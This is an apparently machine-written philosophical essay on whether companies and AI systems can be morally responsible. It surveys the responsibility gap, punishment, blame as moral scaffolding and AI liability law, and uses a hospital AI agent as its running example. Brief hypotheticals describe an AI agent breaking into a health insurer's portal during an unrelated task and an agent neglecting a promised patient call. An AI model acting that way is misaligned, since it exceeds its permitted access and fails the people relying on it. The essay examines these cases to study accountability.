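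A more worrying objection is that companies only apologise to protect themselves. Björnsson and Hess answer that Acme might compensate its victims simply because it believes that this is what one does after causing harm, even if it first adopted that belief for the sake of its image. Many people first adopted their moral beliefs for similar reasons. But Acme is a poor test case, because everything it does follows a public outcry. A better one would be a hospital that finds in an old log that a patient never got a call it had promised her. She has since died and had no family, so nobody will complain. If the hospital still investigates and changes its procedures, its response is hard to dismiss as public relations.

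### Whose mind is it?

According to LeBar (2019), a legal article that discusses this view, Björnsson and Hess must show that the collective itself has the capacities of a moral agent, not merely that its human members do. Critics think this can't be done, because a collective has no mind beyond those of its members. According to Courtenage's *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023), Stephanie Collins holds a version of the critics' view. She thinks a responsible agent needs a felt awareness that it will do wrong, and that a company can be responsible only because some of its members can have this awareness for it.

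Björnsson and Hess compare a company's members to the processes inside a person's head. The nurse's decisions depend on brain events that she doesn't control one by one, but they are still hers because her commitments largely shape how those events turn out. Similarly, Acme's commitments shape what its employees do at work.

The comparison is limited because a clerk, unlike a brain cell, can understand a policy and refuse to carry it out. If all the hospital's staff forgot what a promise was, its rule about missed calls would still be on file, but nobody could apply it to a new case.

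On the other hand, a hospital can lack understanding even when its staff have it. If every complaint goes straight to lawyers whose job is to deny it, the hospital will treat the woman callously even if everyone who works there feels sorry for her. A company is therefore an odd kind of moral agent. It has commitments of its own but relies on its members for understanding, and the way it is organised largely determines whether that understanding affects what it does. It can still be held to account well enough, because the woman can give it reasons and those reasons can change what it does.

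### From companies to AI

Unlike a company, a language-model agent has no members whose understanding it can draw on. List doesn't think this matters in principle. He describes group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, so for him a responsible company is already a kind of responsible AI. If an electronic system can judge its options morally, has the relevant information and controls its choices, he sees no reason to deny that it is fit to be held responsible. Writing in 2021, he thought no existing system met these conditions.

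He answers people who say that the makers must be responsible by comparing makers with parents. Parents help make their children who they are, but we don't normally blame them for what their adult children do. Like the people in a company, the makers and users of an AI system are responsible if they operated, authorised or designed it in the relevant way, but their combined responsibility may again not cover all of the harm.

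List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it. Either arrangement would need financial backing or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous, since there are technical obstacles and other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability to a group fills a responsibility gap only if we have independent grounds for holding that group responsible.

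This second objection seems right about blame. If the hospital's insurer agrees to pay for missed calls, the woman can claim compensation from the insurer, but the insurer hasn't wronged her. But payment is one thing we want from accountability, and often the most urgent.

Courtenage also compares machines with companies but reaches the opposite conclusion. He grants that machines can represent the world, pursue goals and recognise harm much as companies do. His objection is about control, because he thinks designing a machine amounts to secretly fixing what it wants, which would excuse a person from blame. Limiting an agent's choices doesn't excuse it in this way, so one allowed to ring patients only between nine and five could still be to blame for not ringing at all.

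Courtenage says that the argument doesn't excuse the hospital, even though founders design companies too, because manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total. The founders didn't design the wills of the hospital's directors, who can rewrite its policies based on beliefs they have formed themselves. A machine's users and developers aren't parts of it, so their freedom doesn't make the machine free.

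The question of whether design is like manipulation also came up over robots' motives, and the same replies apply here. The new claim is that companies escape this objection. But if a company is free only because its members are, its responsibility looks much less independent of theirs than List and Pettit wanted. The claim also gives strange results for companies that replace their staff with AI. A hospital with one human director and two hundred AI agents would be responsible for its missed calls, but would stop being responsible on the day the director retired and left the agents to run it by the same policies.

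Courtenage makes an exception for "weak" design. He imagines a robot whose makers give it only a general definition of happiness and the goal of making people happy, and leave it to learn the rest. Perhaps such a robot would be free enough to be responsible, though he doesn't say where the threshold is. His standard example of a machine is a facial-recognition program, which can't disagree with its method and decide to stop classifying faces. A general-purpose language model is much closer to the robot. It can object to an instruction, and its makers never planned for most of the tasks it does. But they deliberately trained its values, so it isn't a clear case of weak design.

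### Could anyone punish a machine?

Even if a machine could choose freely, a sanction might be pointless. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, uses this point to argue that machines can't be responsible for what they do. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no mistake about the facts, but it might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

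Sparrow considers three possible culprits. Blaming the programmers is fair only if they were negligent, and they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Besides, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. The commanding officer took a risk by sending it, as he would by firing long-range artillery. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame him for its choice. That leaves the machine, and here Sparrow's argument goes roughly as follows:

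1. If someone is morally responsible for a wrong, punishing them for it must at least make sense.
2. Nothing counts as punishment unless the one who undergoes it can suffer.
3. The suffering must be of a kind that matters to us morally, so that we would feel remorse if the accused turned out to be innocent.
4. No machine in the foreseeable future will be able to suffer like that.
5. So no such machine will be morally responsible for what it does.

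He agrees that we could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, damage it, destroy it or frustrate whatever states in it work like desires. But he doubts that a victim's relatives would think a robot had suffered enough because it couldn't get online to play chess. He argues that if a machine could really suffer, it would be a person, and there would be no point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

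Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Both make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but neither is responsible for those decisions. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because we owe even our enemies the assurance that someone can be held responsible for their deaths. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

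Companies are the obvious counterexample to the view that only something that can suffer can be punished. As Courtenage says, we punish companies although they have no experience of being punished. Sparrow could reply that a fine reaches people who do mind, such as shareholders who lose money and managers who lose bonuses. The hospital's AI agent has nobody inside it for a fine to reach, and if the hospital pays, we have punished the hospital. So we can't simply apply corporate penalties to software.

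The step from punishment to responsibility is harder to defend. Imagine a nurse so serene that no fine, dismissal or prison sentence would trouble her. She broke a promise to a patient out of laziness, now sees that this was wrong, and works hard to put it right. Punishing her would not make her suffer, yet she clearly did wrong. Sparrow might reply that she could still suffer in other ways, such as from toothache, but it would be strange if that were why she was responsible for breaking the promise.

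So the argument shows at most that accountability that involves making wrongdoers suffer doesn't apply to machines without feelings. Other responses might still apply. Staff could stop trusting the agent with promises, tell it why, and give the job back once it had proved reliable. If the agent wants patients to have their results, losing the telephone makes it harder to get what it wants. Retraining is closer to treatment than to a sanction, because it changes what the agent wants without needing its agreement.

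### Harm without a culprit

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) described the same problem three years before Sparrow's article, without relying on punishment. He argued that responsibility requires control. We hold the operator responsible when a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so eventually neither has enough control over it to deserve the blame, which creates what Matthias called the responsibility gap.

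In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias adds that machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so we can't treat every mistake as a defect that a better programmer would have prevented.

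But unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone, as List also says. A man who lets a tiger loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though he couldn't predict whom it would bite. Likewise, whoever sold a robot dog that could teach itself to gallop should have considered the danger to toddlers. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such machines without a proper warning, though he treats that as a separate issue.

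A true gap therefore requires that everybody took proper care. Even then, a harm may just be bad luck, as it would be for the woman if lightning destroyed the hospital's telephone system. List uses Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which there is a responsibility gap if an entity that can act, but isn't itself responsible, does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, and for which a normal human *would* have been responsible if they had done it. Suppose the hospital's agent noticed its promise to the woman and put it off all day because appointment reminders were quicker to send. A clerk who did that would be to blame. If the hospital and the supplier had tested the agent carefully, and it had never done anything like this before, there may be a gap.

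On this definition, a responsibility gap can exist only if the entity that failed has some agency but is not a full moral agent, which is where Sparrow places child soldiers. If it has no more agency than lightning, its failure was an accident, and if it is a full moral agent, it is to blame.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon sort the replies to Matthias into three kinds. Some philosophers say people do meet the usual conditions for responsibility, some say these cases are accidents and our wish to blame someone is misguided, and some want to change the conditions. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who believes in the gap and also thinks our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible. This makes sense, since on that view a community could close a gap by changing its practices. But anyone who thinks a community can blame the wrong person will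 want to know whether the new practice is any fairer.

Daniel Tigard thinks that the gap looks wider than it is because people treat responsibility as one thing. In Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, he draws on Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability, so that where one kind fails, another may still hold. The hospital's agent shows how this could work:

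- **Attributability.** If the agent regularly puts trivial tasks ahead of frightened patients, the missed call reflects a lasting tendency in it. A single random error wouldn't.
- **Answerability.** We can ask why it didn't ring. It is answerable only if its reply reports the considerations that actually moved it, and if showing it that they were bad ones can change what it does next.
- **Accountability.** This is the most doubtful, for the reasons that Sparrow gives. Tigard does discuss sanctions for AI, but he expects them to work less well on systems that are more intelligent than we are.

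List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka that robots carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct how a robot reached a decision. The box would make the robot easier to explain, but it wouldn't make the robot answerable, just as a brain scan wouldn't make the three-year-old answerable. The recording would be most useful for checking whether the robot's own account was true.

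Tigard's reply only partly closes the gap. The woman may learn that the agent has a bad tendency and hear an honest explanation, and still feel that nobody has suffered any consequences for what happened to her. Tigard concedes that his mechanisms fall short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to people. In a follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), he says that AI isn't similar enough to us in kind to bear the same sorts of responsibility, and that we should look for responsibility mainly among humans.

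### What courts and governments do

Courts and legislatures have so far also looked to the companies behind AI systems for accountability. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website said he couldn't apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

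The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

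Some American states have since written similar rules into law. Under a 2024 Utah statute, a business that breaks certain consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or did the act. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies more widely. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused it autonomously, but can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

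Europe has moved more slowly. Medsker and Virmani (2026) report in *The accountability vacuum* that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and that meaningful enforcement of its AI Act has been delayed to 2027–2028.

A government would also have good reason to turn to the company if an agent did something nobody asked for. Suppose an AI company's agent, while working on an unrelated task, broke into a public health insurer's data portal. The company could explain, pay and change how its agents work. It would probably still be there to answer more questions a year later, while the copy that broke in might have shut down within the hour.

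Medsker and Virmani come close to concluding that the law has decided that AI systems aren't moral agents. They argue that engineers call a system "autonomous" if it works without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers after Kant use the word for someone who can give herself moral laws. They are right that confusing the two meanings lets companies avoid responsibility by blaming their software, but they also say that whatever a system seems to decide is always the result of objectives and limits that humans chose. That claim is too strong for a system that sometimes surprises even its makers, and the case for holding companies liable doesn't depend on it.

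Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the patient can usually sue the hospital, but that doesn't mean the nurse isn't a moral agent. Owners can also be liable for harm their dogs cause. Since the law can hold someone liable whether or not a moral agent caused the harm, a company's liability for its AI agent is compatible with the AI being a moral agent or not being one. A California statute also leaves open whether an AI was autonomous, but stops defendants from using its autonomy as a defence.

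Giving an AI system legal personhood would not settle whether it can be held to account either. In a 2017 report, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. If the hospital's agent had this status and a fund to pay claims from, the woman could sue it and get her money. But unless the agent cared about the fund, or the hospital had to top it up, nobody would be worse off for the payment, and the hospital would have less reason than before to make sure that the next patient got her call.

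## Can one kind of condition stand in for the other?

Suppose the hospital's agent doesn't really understand promises. Perhaps people could make up for this by treating it as responsible anyway. Or suppose nobody treats a certain woman as responsible. Perhaps she is a moral agent all the same, because of what she is like. Whether one kind of condition can stand in for the other depends on how the two kinds relate, and there are four main possibilities:

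1. **Capacities are enough.** Anything with the right capacities is a moral agent, whatever its relations with others.
2. **Standing is enough.** Anything that a community's practices treat as a fit target for praise and blame is a moral agent, whatever it is like inside.
3. **It takes both.** A moral agent must have the right capacities and must also have the right standing among others.
4. **Each builds the other.** Someone develops and keeps the capacities of a moral agent because others hold her responsible, and they have reason to hold her responsible because she can develop those capacities.

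We can apply the internal and external conditions to three cases. A sailor has lived alone on an island since a shipwreck, and he torments the wild goats for fun. Parents are teaching their three-year-old to keep his promises. A machine has behaved well for years, but nobody knows whether it understands or cares about anything.

| | Castaway | Child | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacities are enough | A moral agent, if he still has the capacities he had before the wreck | A moral agent as soon as he has the capacities | A moral agent if it has the capacities, which nobody knows |
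| Standing is enough | No reason to call him one while he is alone | A moral agent once adults blame him in earnest | A moral agent if people treat it as one |
| It takes both | Not a moral agent while he is alone | Needs the capacities, and adults who take him seriously | Unknown, and it would also need people to admit it |
| Each builds the other | Still a moral agent, though he may get out of practice | Partly one already, and becoming more of one because adults treat him that way | Depends on what criticism does to it over time |

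The castaway, like the nurse in her lighthouse, can do wrong with nobody around to blame him. So moral agency can't require both capacities and standing, at least if standing means that other people actually hold him responsible. If it means only that a visitor could fairly blame him, his capacities are enough to give him standing.

The machine is a problem for the view that standing is enough, because the hospital could then make it a moral agent by sending a memo to its staff. The view that capacities are enough avoids both mistakes, but it has trouble with the case of the child. Parents start holding children responsible before the children have the capacities, which on this view looks like either a mistake or a trick.

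### Learning through blame

McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, describes two ways of reading Strawson on responsibility and offers an account that differs from both. On the first reading, being responsible is like being fashionable. You can be wrong about whether your shoes are fashionable, but the people who set the fashion can't all be wrong, because their norms decide the matter. On the second, being responsible is like being red. We notice redness only because we have the eyes we do, but everyone could be wrong about an object's colour in strange light. McGeer rejects the comparison with fashion because it would mean that courts could make animals responsible by adopting norms for putting them on trial.

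She thinks the comparison with redness is closer to the truth, but that it struggles to explain why anyone deserves blame. On the usual version, a nurse can respond to moral reasons in much the way that a glass is fragile, because the way she is made means she would respond to them in a wide range of circumstances. But a fragile glass sometimes lands on a stone floor without breaking, and we attribute that to chance. If similar chance explains why the nurse didn't ring, she seems to deserve sympathy more than blame. Saying that she was lazy doesn't help. If she couldn't overcome her laziness, it seems unfair to blame her, and if she could, we still have to explain why she didn't.

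McGeer's solution is to treat the capacity as a skill. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, she points out that skills take practice to acquire and more to keep, as people discover when they try to speak a language they knew as children. Someone can learn target shooting without anyone else's reactions, because they can see where each shot hit the target. Other skills need feedback from people, because they involve following norms that people work out together and keep changing. McGeer thinks responding to moral reasons is one of these skills. For example, whether a text message counts as the promised call depends partly on what patients and staff have come to expect of each other.

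Blame provides some of the feedback. If the nurse accepts the woman's complaint and the woman forgives her, the nurse may become more confident that she can do better. But the nurse might instead be indignant, because she had told the woman to expect the call in the evening and it was only noon. In that case the woman may be the one with something to learn. McGeer calls attitudes like blame "proleptic", meaning that they help bring about what they presuppose.

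This fits the child's case well. Suppose his mother says, "You told Grandma you'd show her your drawing, and she was waiting." She is talking as if he could have seen this for himself. He can't quite do that yet, but hearing it helps him see it next time. Being treated as responsible a little early is part of how he becomes responsible. It wouldn't work much earlier, because reproach can't teach a newborn about promises.

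So McGeer's account still has an internal condition, though an undemanding one. The agent must be susceptible to other people's reactive attitudes and experience them "as a form of moral address". One worry is that people who are susceptible to blame may learn to do the right thing only for the wrong reasons. The boy might learn only that broken promises make his mother cross. McGeer could reply that a child who merely dreads a cross voice isn't experiencing it as moral address. That seems right, but it means the boy must already have some idea that his mother is asking something of him and that she might have a point. How others treat someone can therefore make up for missing capacities only for a while, and only if the person already has the beginnings of them.

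The castaway also fits McGeer's account fairly well. He may get worse at judging what people owe one another, just as he might get worse at speaking. He can slow this down by imagining what his sister would say about the goats. *A sketch of a pragmatist account of the relational constitution and enactment* (Abbott, 2025) draws on the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who thought that we learn to see ourselves as others see us. Someone who has learned this can go on doing it alone. But the castaway hardly needs anyone's feedback to know that the goats are in pain, so McGeer's claim that moral skill is essentially social is more convincing for promises than for cruelty.

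Her treatment of desert is less satisfying. She thinks that when we tell someone "you could have done otherwise", we are mainly urging them to do better and telling them that they can. Deserving blame is then, roughly, deserving the feedback one needs to stay a responsible person. This is a humane idea, but the woman may think the nurse deserves her anger even if the nurse retires tomorrow and never makes another promise to a patient. In *Building Better Beings*, Vargas makes the more modest claim that we can justify these practices as a whole by how they help us to be agents. That could be true even if something else makes a particular person deserve blame.

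### Could blame teach a machine?

McGeer doesn't discuss AI, but her account suggests four conditions the hospital's agent would have to meet for blame to work on it as it works on the child. The complaint would need to have a lasting effect, which rules out an agent that forgets every conversation. The agent would also have to change because of the content of the complaint, not just because someone was displeased. It would need to be able to dispute the complaint, since the woman is sometimes wrong. And over the months it should need less correction because it has started to notice such problems before anyone complains.

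Developers can retrain the agent without any of this, and could just as well retrain it to break its promises. Unjustified blame, by contrast, is supposed to fail. If the woman is furious about a call that the agent never promised, a good agent will politely explain that it made no such promise and go on as before. Developers who used her fury as a training signal would change the agent anyway.

Some training falls between conversation and bare reward. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) describes Constitutional AI, a method in which a model's answers are criticized using a written list of principles and then revised in response. This is more like a conversation than a bare reward is, because the criticism gives a reason. But nothing in the procedure, as Stenseke describes it, allows the model to win an argument about a principle.

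The difference isn't sharp for children either. A two-year-old may stop hitting his sister only because hitting gets him told off, and his parents may be quite satisfied with that for now. They expect him to understand the reason later. (Whether values that someone else instilled can be an agent's own is a separate question.)

An experiment could help show which kind of correction is at work. After a missed call, testers could give one copy of the agent the woman's full complaint and another copy only a low score. Both copies might then ring patients more reliably. But if only the copy given the complaint also became more careful about letters and messages that patients were waiting for, the reason in the complaint would have made the difference. The testers should also try a complaint that gives a bad reason, to check whether the agent simply does whatever the longest message suggests.

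### Capacities and relations together

Stenseke thinks it is a mistake to treat capacities and relations as rivals. Capacity-focused and practice-focused views usually agree about human adults. They can disagree about an AI companion, whose users may treat it as a moral agent even though it lacks the capacities, and about people whose society refuses to recognise capacities they obviously have.

There is a similar dispute about moral patients. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) hold that moral consideration arises from relationships between entities rather than from their fixed attributes. Others think it depends on whether something can feel pleasure and pain.

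Stenseke (2023), in *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency*, proposes that moral relationships are "transrelational", meaning that they include facts about what someone is like but also go beyond them. For example, a nurse's relationship with her patient depends on what the nurse can understand and do. It also includes what they owe each other, which you couldn't work out from a list of the nurse's abilities.

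In his later thesis, Stenseke argues that capacities and practices build each other over several timescales. The longest is natural and cultural history. For example, living in groups presumably helped shape what humans can feel and understand, which in turn affected the rules their groups could have. The next is a single person's development, and McGeer's account fits here. The shortest is everyday life, in which one argument on a ward may confirm a rule about promised calls or start to change it.

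Stenseke thinks that interactions between humans and machines aren't yet stable and regular enough to produce norms as substantial as those between humans. This seems right about the hospital's agent, because patients can't form stable expectations of it if an update changes its behavior every few months. He also suggests that relationships with machines needn't imitate human ones, and that new kinds of relationship might be more interesting.

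The theory explains well why capacities and practices mostly fit together in humans, but it is less helpful when they don't fit, which is when we most need a theory. If a society refuses to listen to people who can give and answer reasons, it should change its practices. If people blame a chatbot that understands nothing, they should probably change their practices too, though someone could instead try to build a chatbot that understands more. We can know that capacities and practices shape each other without knowing which of them to change. Stenseke distinguishes what moral agency is from what it ought to be, but in both of these examples we judge whether the practice has gone wrong by looking at the capacities.

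### When a device supplies the capacity

The distinction between internal and external conditions assumes that we know where the agent ends. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) question this assumption by discussing "AI-extenders", devices that do part of their users' thinking but don't act on their own. Their definition of moral agency, adapted from Himma's, has three conditions. For each, they imagine one device that enables someone to meet the condition and another that prevents it.

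| Condition | A device that helps | A device that harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can make free choices | A smart shirt helps Mari, who has severe borderline personality disorder, to control her impulses. | An assistant plans so much of Reko's life that he no longer makes his own choices. |
| Can work out what to do in the light of moral reasons | A helmet tells Riku, who has trouble reading emotions, when he has upset someone. | A memory enhancer feeds Jari scenes that never happened, and he bases his moral decisions on them. |
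| Has the motivation and ability to act on this | A pump boosts the mood of Lisa, who has depression, when she is trying to do what she has decided is right. | A "moral enhancer" tells Sari what to do, and she loses her motivation because its prompts don't feel like hers. |

Telakivi and colleagues count Mari and her shirt together as a moral agent, but describe Reko as a moral agent whose assistant is getting in his way. They treat the cases differently because, in their view, certain capacities make something a moral agent, so whatever helps make up those capacities is part of the agent, and whatever blocks them isn't.

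Suppose the shirt fails one afternoon and Mari screams at a colleague. If the shirt is part of her, as this rule implies, her outburst looks like an ordinary lapse of self-control. Yet most people would say she had an excuse, as they would if a man's hearing aid failed and he didn't respond to a call for help. So it may be better to say that Mari is the agent and needs the shirt to exercise one of her capacities.

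These cases show that "internal" can't simply mean "inside the skin", but they don't show that standing can replace a capacity. Riku's helmet helps because it alerts him when he has upset someone, and it would help just as much if his colleagues thought it was an ordinary hat.

Devices also differ from the help McGeer describes because they may weaken the abilities they support, whereas the boy's mother wants him to manage without her one day. Telakivi and colleagues mention a taxi driver who navigates a city expertly with an app but would be almost lost without it. They worry that people who hand over moral decisions could lose the ability to make them, which matters more than losing the ability to read a map. A nurse whose software reminds her of every promise may get worse at noticing that a patient is waiting.

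### Deciding whom to admit

Behdadi and Munthe think we should stop asking whether machines are moral agents. They argue that people in this debate use so many concepts of moral agency that they often aren't disagreeing about the same thing, and that their conclusions give little guidance to anyone who has to decide what to do with a machine. They would rather ask how far to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, which we could discuss without using the term "moral agency".

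The answer would depend on how valuable a machine's work is, what harm it might do, and how including the machine would affect people's relations with one another. Behdadi and Munthe suggest comparing very advanced machines that learn to children, whom we gradually come to view differently as they grow up. The hospital might let its agent book appointments at first, then promise calls, and only much later decide which promises to break in an emergency.

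They also make a precautionary argument. If we want our way of identifying moral agents to have good results, they say, we should prefer including things that aren't moral agents to excluding things that are. A similar argument is persuasive for moral patients, because ignoring real suffering is usually much worse than being kind to something that can't suffer. The argument is weaker for moral agents. Wrongly including the hospital's agent could let managers shift blame onto it, while wrongly excluding it might do it very little harm if it can do wrong but has no feelings or interests of its own. People who were wrongly excluded lost a great deal, but unlike such an agent, they could suffer and had their own lives to run.

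Precaution works better if we apply it to one practice at a time. Asking the agent why it didn't ring and taking its answer seriously does little harm, even if it turns out to understand nothing. Accepting its apology in place of the hospital's would harm the woman much more.

Any test for moral agency faces what Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. It may be unable to include everyone who should count without also including some machines. Requiring guilt excludes people who never feel it, and requiring someone to remember last week's promises excludes people with severe amnesia. But if we only require sensible replies to complaints, a chatbot may qualify. Behdadi and Munthe aren't sure how serious the problem is. They allow that there might be good ethical grounds for excluding some people whom we now include, though most of us would want to avoid that conclusion.

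People may have a claim to be treated as moral agents that doesn't depend on passing a test. A man with amnesia might be deeply hurt if his family stopped taking his promises seriously, which gives them a reason to keep taking them seriously. That reason wouldn't apply to a machine that nothing could hurt. Even for the man, it is a reason to treat him as a moral agent but doesn't show that he is one.

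Deciding whom to admit is hard without asking about capacities again. The hospital should let its agent promise to call only if the agent can notice a promise and keep it. Staff should ask for its reasons only if its answers are connected to what made it act. Behdadi and Munthe may therefore seem to have only renamed the old question.

Their best reply is that they never meant to get rid of capacities. They say that every feature from the old debate can come back as a possible requirement for taking part in some practice, but we now have to say what each requirement is for. The hospital can find out whether its agent keeps promises without first settling whether the agent is conscious, and can withdraw permission if things go badly. People who disagree about whether moral agents need feelings could still agree to let it promise calls, and that the hospital must answer for the agent's promises.

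This is a good reply for practices we can judge by their results, but it is less convincing for blame. If the woman wants to know whether the agent wronged her, it won't help to tell her that patients who complain to it get their calls on time. She needs to know whether it understood that she was waiting, and whether that mattered to it.
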